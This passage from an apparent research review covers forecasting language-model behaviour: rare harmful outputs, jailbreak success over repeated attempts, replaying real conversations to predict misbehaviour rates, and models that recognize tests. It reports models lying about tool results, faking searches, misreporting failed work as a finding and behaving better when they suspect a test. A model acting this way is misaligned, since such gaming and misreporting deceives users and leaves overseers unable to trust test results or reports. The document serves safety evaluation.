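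These predictions held on a set of contact networks that Itkin had kept out of the earlier work. A second test used a simulated economy in which households decide whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin fitted a 12-parameter formula to the decisions of a DeepSeek model and varied who shared which misreadings. All five predictions held for spending, but two failed for work. Itkin had predicted that with independent misreadings the error would shrink as the group grew, but it stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200.

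Itkin traced the failure to the curvature of the response. Suppose agents work with probability 0.85 when they read the signal correctly, 0.92 when they read it too high and 0.72 when they read it too low. If half err each way, the average is 0.82, and adding agents will not bring it back to 0.85. Itkin proposed this explanation after the result, but it also accounted for the second failure without new parameters. Going from 5 to 80 communities should have cut the error by a factor of 4, but the measured factor was 1.93, close to the 2.0 implied by the curvature. When Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of answers from five developers' models, the three main predictions held in 12.

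Itkin describes the tests as blind, but entered the predictions and results in the project's public records at the same time, so outsiders cannot confirm that the predictions came first. The simulated households also followed the fitted formula rather than a live language model, so the second test is better evidence for the mathematics of averaging than for the formula's description of DeepSeek.

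The same paper shows that a simulated economy can reproduce an economic law without its agents behaving realistically. The original version of the economy, run by GPT agents, had reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin replaced the agents with coin flips and got −0.998, because output in the simulation depends almost entirely on how many agents work.

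### Real platforms

Nobody appears to have tested a group model fitted in the laboratory against a real platform of AI agents. The obvious candidate is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups within a week. El and colleagues mention it only as possible future work, and Baumann and Starnini have not yet tested their predictions on real social networks.

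Studies of Moltbook have so far described what happened there without predicting it from measurements of single agents, and they disagree about how much the agents influence one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical regularities of human communities. However, *Form Without Function* (2026) reported that votes carried little information, agents rarely reciprocated, and changes to the platform's firm instructions altered behavior overnight. As the coincidence with Phi-4-mini showed, a familiar group-level pattern is not enough to determine which account is right.

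A proper test would fit a response function in advance, record what each agent saw, and compare the predicted posts and votes with the real ones. If *Form Without Function* is right, the fitted parameters might hold only until the instructions next change. Identifying the agents is also a problem, because *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the early platform had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person was behind an account.

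## Rare behavior and repeated attempts

The response functions of agents in a group describe behavior common enough to count in a few hundred trials. Some behavior that developers most want to prevent is much rarer. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

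A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because a query causes it only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind by sending 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A query that looks safe in a single trial can therefore have a small but measurable probability of failure.

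### Extending a line through the worst queries

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

1. For each of the m test queries, estimate the probability p that an answer shows the behavior.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed.
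4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log(share) = slope × ψ + intercept.
5. For the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and turn the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000. Suppose the fitted line has a slope of −5.68 and an intercept of −19.5.

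| Worst query in | Score | Probability of the behavior | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | range of the test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | range of the test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. A straight line through the plain logarithm of p would give a probability of 1 for the worst query in 100,000 and 100 for the worst in a million. The forecast is still sensitive to a few scores. If the probability at one in 1,000 had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, a line through the two test points would give 1.2% for the worst query in a million instead of 6.5%.

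Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws tends toward one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that falls exponentially, so the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by a loose analogy with scaling laws in training, since drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a kind of optimization. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but it still has to be confirmed with data.

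The same line also gives the share of queries above any danger threshold, and the probability of at least one bad output when every query gets one answer. This probability can be high even if no query is very dangerous. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### The original tests

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers measured the probability that a Claude model would give a specific harmful answer, or a key word in it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked most of them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast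 was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one bad output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the Gumbel-tail method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

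Checking for one fixed answer is a crude way to measure harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in each answer. The method's average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. The larger sets in this check had at most 10,000 queries. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, where the queries differed in the instructions that set up the assistant, the method's average error was 0.06, half that of the bell curve.

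### Harder tests in 2026

Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and estimated the risk of every version. They used a random 30% of the versions to predict the chance that the worst of the other 70% would exceed a given risk, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and nearly every request had versions in both. Rewording had large effects, although none of the rewordings was meant as an attack. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request in its original form, and a 19% chance in its most dangerous rewording.

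Schwarzer and Niekum used the Gumbel-tail method to forecast how likely models were to start a reply with an offensive word, testing it on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger prompt set. At the worst set size for each model, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend across model sizes. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and picking the worst set size for each model makes the errors look larger.

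They divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is luck in which queries rank highest in the test. With the usual way of assigning shares to ranks, this tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. The second is curvature, because a real tail may not be straight. If scores approach a ceiling, for example, the line runs past it. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 new ones, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, including reply length and the toxicity of prompts. For another measure based on offensive words, it was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts with one fixed safety margin.

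The third part is the most dangerous because it doesn't show up in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a kind of attack that works far better than any other. A test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, but a million queries in deployment will include about 100 such attacks. The ten highest test scores may lie on a perfect line, but that line describes only the ordinary queries. No method can correct for this using only ordinary queries unless those queries carry some information about the rare kind.

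### When use differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines a tail probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. When Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated prompts, the estimated probability of extremely long or repetitive replies changed substantially. Developers can get more realistic queries by replaying real conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that replay has too little resolution for very rare events.

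A close match between the two distributions is not enough either. If they differ in only two queries per million, the usual measures of overall difference are close to zero, but those two queries can determine the worst case in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the resulting gap can be arbitrarily large. They also tried a larger mismatch in a game where users try to extract a secret password from the model. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Real attackers would make the mismatch worse, since they change their queries in response to refusals and share the ones that work.

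Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. An earlier attempt on the same prompts also improved the forecasts, but the resulting models replied mostly with asterisks. The method also needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of query, so it cannot prepare a model for an attack nobody has thought of.

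### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Rare outcomes also become likely when someone keeps trying. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, this chance falls exponentially to 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after 50. But in 2024 two groups of researchers found that average success over a set of problems follows a power law in the number of attempts. One group studied mathematics and coding problems, and the other studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training.

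Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold at once. If f(p) is the density of success probabilities across the problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When all values of p are equally common, f(p) = 1 and the integral is exactly 1/(k + 1). Average failure is then 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. No single problem follows this curve. The models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones.

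More generally, suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is small. For large k, only small values of p matter, and (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting z = kp gives

average failure ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·k^(−b) · ∫ z^(b−1)·e^(−z) dz

The last integral does not depend on k, so average failure falls as k^(−b). Intuitively, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share of all problems is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero.

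The table shows the average failure rate for three sets of problems in which p has density b·p^(b−1), and for one set in which every problem has the same p.

| Set of problems | 9 attempts | 99 attempts | 999 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very hard problems (b = 0.5) | 28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| All values of p equally common (b = 1) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Few very hard problems (b = 2) | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
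| Every problem has p = 0.5 | 0.2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The exponent b therefore describes how many problems in the set are very hard for a particular model. Removing every problem with p below 0.1 from the second set would lower average failure after 99 attempts from 1% to 0.00003% and eliminate the power law, without any change to the model. Two models' exponents are comparable only on the same problems, and even then each exponent mostly reflects the problems that are hardest for that model.

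The data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and the failure rate on each fell exponentially as attempts increased. The average failure rate followed a power law except in jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster. Attackers broke that model on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average decline. The researchers suspect power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because a clean power law is more likely to attract researchers' interest.

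### Forecasting success after many attempts

A developer might use ten attempts per problem to predict success after thousands of attempts by extending a straight line on logarithmic axes. This forecast can fail because the early attempts may follow a different power law from the later ones. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.01/k^0.2, where the second term comes from a small group of very hard problems. After ten attempts, the first term is eight times the second, so a line fitted to those attempts mostly follows the first term. After 10,000 attempts, the first term is 0.005% and the second is 0.16%, so a forecast based on the first term alone would put the failure rate more than 30 times too low.

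*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasting methods on three sets of problems with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. An adaptation of Schaeffer and colleagues' method, which fits a distribution to the estimated success rates, gave predictions that were too low for large numbers of attempts. The most accurate method assumed that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1, and fitted it directly to the counts of successes and failures. It also allocated more attempts to the hardest problems, which matter most for the forecast.

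Even 10,000 attempts are too few to measure success rates much below one in 10,000, and some problems may be impossible for a given model. If 2% of problems are impossible, the average failure rate will never fall below 2%, however many attempts the model makes, while a fitted power law continues toward zero. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and found 19 chains that no model completed in any of eight attempts. Those chains may be impossible or only very hard, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all eight 66% of the time.

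The formula (1 − p)^k also requires independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude agents that learn from error messages and attackers who adapt their prompts, both of which could succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. Conditions shared across attempts have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds exactly when a software tool works, and the tool is broken in half of all sessions. A single attempt succeeds half the time, so the formula gives ten attempts a 99.9% chance of at least one success. If all ten are in the same session, the true chance is 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such hidden conditions can only lower the chance of at least one success, compared with independent attempts that have the same average success rate.

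*UpSkill* (2026) makes a rough correction for correlated attempts using the same formula that applies to correlated test questions. If the outcomes of attempts have a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Switching to another model may not help much. In the coding study, when two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures were on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent.

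## Predicting behavior after release

A forecast of rare failures assumes that the queries in use resemble those in the test. Other numbers measured before release depend on similar assumptions. If testers want to know how often a model will produce hateful content for its users, the quantity they need is

rate in use = sum over all inputs of (share of real traffic) × (probability of the behavior on that input)

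A test gives the same kind of sum with other shares and sometimes other probabilities. The result carries over to real use if

- the inputs occur in about the same proportions,
- the model has the same tools and standing instructions,
- the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and
- users do not change what they ask once they have the new model.

Tests rarely meet the first condition, often on purpose. OpenAI keeps a collection of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the hard prompts for that category, but in only 0.038% of its replies to users, about 400 times less often. Hard prompts can still show whether a new model misbehaves less than an old one when provoked. But a developer can't use them to forecast the rate in replies to users without a way to convert one rate into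 the other.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to avoid the conversion by testing on real inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
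2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, count the replies that show each known kind. The share of such replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare.

The forecast has no fitted parameters. It covers one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment and lying about tool results. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

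The forecast and the measured outcome both depend on the graders' verdicts. If a grader missed half of all lies, it would miss them before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate. The comparison therefore tests how well replay predicts the graders' verdicts. How well it predicts the true rates also depends on how accurate the graders are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

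With 20 behaviors and three releases, there were 60 forecasts to check. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Forecasts can correlate strongly with outcomes just because some behaviors are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Across its 20 behaviors, the published forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of about 0.88 on the logarithmic scale, but reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have given about 0.87.

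The direction of change is a better test. Hard prompts exist for nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change. In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed less, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, both close to chance.

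The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Actual rate | Replay | Previous model's rate | Fit to hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | none |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | none |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | none |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hateful content | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
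| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would predict better than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, and replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but not on average. It did better on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine.

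OpenAI emphasizes the behaviors that changed, since those matter most for a decision to release. But a forecaster does not know in advance which behaviors will change. Selecting them afterward also biases the comparison against the old rates, because by definition every behavior in that group changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay is most useful as a warning that a rate is about to change, as the rate of lying about tools did when it tripled. For a behavior whose rate stays the same, replay mostly adds error to the rate the developer already has.

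The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table also date from after the release, because the researchers improved the simulation in the following weeks. They finalized the new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Their forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either the old rates or the hard prompts.

### A small formula for comparison

The last column of the table comes from a parametric model. For each behavior, the researchers fitted

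log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's failure rate. Replay had the better score on six of the nine behaviors.

The fit for sexual content shows how such a formula can mislead. The three older models failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, and their failure rates in use were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. A line fits the logarithms of these rates closely, with an R² of about 0.97, but its slope is about −0.96, so it predicts fewer failures in use for models that fail more of the test. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, and the formula predicted a low rate in use of 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was twice that.

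For nonviolent wrongdoing, the slope had the expected sign, but GPT-5.4 did not fail on any hard prompt, a result well outside the range of the fit. From this result, the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4. In both examples, the fit that failed had two parameters and three data points. A formula that shared some of its parameters across behaviors would have been a stronger baseline.

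### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this much less than its predecessor. Its actual rate was three times its predecessor's and 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between the replayed rate and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulation, because the model and the conversations are the same. They also compared this replay with one of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, where any difference must come from a change in what users asked. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different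 software from what serves users, and they have since corrected this.

This suggests that users' requests did not change much between these releases. The result may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, since old conversations contain few requests for it. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The rate of the typical behavior varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also revising the model's instructions during those weeks. A rate measured in one week may therefore not predict the next week's rate well, even for the same model.

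Replay can also find problems that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in replayed conversations before that release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT during the period, so this success is a single case, and it involved a fairly common behavior.

### Models that recognize a test

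If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, any number fitted to its test results can be wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.12%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be 1.9%, 16 times the measured rate.

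Held-out data from the same tests cannot reveal this problem. If suspicion shifts every logit by the same amount, the fitted constant term, such as the field in an Ising rule, includes that shift. The formula then predicts the held-out answers well because they were shifted too. A constant shift would not change a ratio of two weights, such as willingness to pay, but a change in the weights themselves would.

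Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In one, a separate copy of the model read finished conversations and judged whether each came from a test. It labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those in every group of traditional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios meant to elicit deception. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

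The other two measures were based on the model's written reasoning. In 0.018% of real conversations, the model explicitly considered that its alignment was being tested, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about the people or systems overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

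A model can recognize a test without acting on it, and a copy asked directly whether it is being tested will notice more than a model busy with a task. But the graders also judged that thoughts about being tested influenced decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replay. The evidence is strong that replay removes most of the cues. It is weaker for the rare conversations that matter most for safety, because a real request for something dangerous may also look like a test, and an average over ordinary chats would not show how the model treats it.

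### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, so the OpenAI team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across behaviors, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they were right about which of two models would misbehave more.

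*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65. Part of that again reflects which behaviors are common in every model, so Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models separately for each behavior. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57, which suggests that the old conversations bring out differences between new models. Replaying them also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the models that wrote the original replies had never shown it.

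The predictions were much worse for behaviors tied to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these behaviors about 37 times those for other behaviors. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misalignment, because six of the eight misalignment behaviors involve tools or long tasks. It is still plausible that the predictions were worse for these behaviors, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages.

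Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by asking a grader to flag anything misaligned in replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, a tool that stages artificial high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats may therefore help predict dangerous behavior. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as inventing facts. Both methods could then be measuring one general factor, much as one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, and neither ranking would be very useful for predicting rare, serious failures.

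### When the model acts through tools

Replay is harder when a model acts on other systems as well as writing replies. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on the state of those systems at that moment. Developers often cannot restore that state. If they let an unreleased model act on live systems instead, it could cause the damage they want to forecast.

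Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

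The researchers tuned the imitator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so another judge might still notice differences. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, which gave rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. For the next model, GPT-5.5, replay predicted more misbehavior in most categories, but the researchers do not compare these predictions with later outcomes. The original session also helps the imitator less when the new model takes a different path, which is most likely where the new model's behavior has changed.

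### Equal index scores, unequal work

Capability forecasts have the same problem with inputs. The formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index gives two models with the same index score the same expected score on any other test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Fable averaged 82% on the hand-graded work tasks and Astra averaged 65%. The gap is 0.9 logits, about the same as between a 50% chance and a 71% chance.

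A month earlier, the index had predicted the results on the work tasks better. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two models tied at 65% on the October version of the tasks. That version had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap over 11 tasks would be 7.5 points. A measured gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points.

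One reason for such gaps is that the index reduces several abilities to one. Lee's separate index for software engineering reverses the overall order, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. Rankings also depend on the choice of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite weak results in software engineering. A company cannot tell from either ranking which model would do its own work better, because "real work" covers at least as many different abilities as benchmarks do.

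The percentages are also easy to misread. A score of 65% on Epoch's tasks means that the output met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, and Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. None of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee on any task. The average work score could therefore rise steadily with the index score for years while the share of tasks a company can hand over stays near zero, and then climbs quickly.

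### Success and task length in real use

Time horizons are measured on fixed sets of tasks. Usage records can show whether success also falls with task length when people choose the tasks. In a January report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million conversations from its Claude.ai app and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Most came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the exchange had succeeded.

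In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours, and a straight line through the data crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's tests give the same model a 50% horizon of about two hours. The two horizons are fairly close, but the API figures imply a slope of roughly 0.2 logits per doubling of task length, while 0.6 is typical of METR's fits. With a slope of 0.6 and a 3.5-hour horizon, a model would succeed on 84% of half-hour tasks and 39% of six-hour tasks. In use, the model failed more often than this on short tasks and less often on long ones.

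Several features of the data would flatten the curve. Errors in Claude's time estimates mix short tasks with long ones. Each API record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so an exchange can fail without the whole task failing. Users also choose which tasks to bring. Suppose we split all ten-hour tasks into two equal groups, and a model can complete 70% of the tasks in one group and 10% in the other. A test that draws tasks at random from both groups will find a success rate of 40%, but the usage records will show 70% if users have learned which tasks suit the model and bring only those.

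Selection can hide progress. If a new model completes 50% of the second group and users start to bring both kinds, the recorded success rate falls from 70% to 60%, although the new model is at least as good at everything. Anthropic warns that, for a similar reason, better models might not show better results in this data. In a later report from March, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and get successful answers more often, so users do adapt to the models.

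Success on Claude.ai fell much more slowly with task length, and Anthropic estimates that it would drop to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes this long horizon partly to users who break a task into steps and correct the model along the way. If so, the horizon measures what a person and a model can do together.

The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the formula. Suppose success is 67% on three-hour tasks and is falling at that point by one percentage point per extra hour. A straight line reaches 50% at 20 hours. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time, the kind METR uses, with the same value and slope at three hours, reaches 50% only after more than 500 hours. Both curves could look reasonable over the range where most of the data lie. A company can use records of this kind to estimate how often requests like its current ones succeed, but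 they are a poor check on METR's horizons, which describe a model working alone on tasks it could not avoid.

### Whether replay makes fitted formulas unnecessary

Relying on real inputs removes most of the steps at which a formula can fail. The model receives customers' own requests in full, so nobody has to decide which features of a prompt matter or assume that a weight measured on constructed hotel pairs holds for real requests. In OpenAI's comparison, replay usually beat a formula fitted to test results, and it covered behaviors for which no test existed. A travel company that wants to know what a new agent will book next month would do better to replay last month's requests than to fit a choice model.

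However, replay requires past traffic and a finished model. A developer deciding whether to train a model with 300 times the computing power doesn't have the model yet, and a company entering a new market has no past traffic from it. Replay also can't show what customers would choose if prices doubled, unless someone edits the old requests, and it can't show how a thousand agents would behave when they read one another's messages. A formula can at least make a prediction in these cases, but trusting it requires evidence that its parameters stay valid when conditions change. For many formulas fitted to language models, that evidence is limited or negative.

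Simple replay also can't measure rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. If risky conversations are 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them counts for a fiftieth as much as it would in a random sample. A developer could also measure the probability of failure on each replayed conversation and use a formula to extrapolate the tail of these probabilities, which would base the tail forecast on realistic inputs.

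Combining the methods may help with common behaviors too. Replay put the rate of harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. It was too low both times, probably for some of the same reasons. A forecaster could take only the ratio from replay and apply it to the known rate of the older model:

forecast = 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

This is a parametric model with one parameter per behavior, the factor by which replay is off, and it assumes the factor is the same for both models. Shared errors cancel in a similar way when AIPW corrects benchmark scores. For harassment, the adjusted forecast is much closer to the actual rate than replay's forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the actual rate was 110, and the adjustment would have moved the forecast further from it, from 92 to 81. A developer would therefore need records from several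 more releases to learn whether the factor is stable enough to use.
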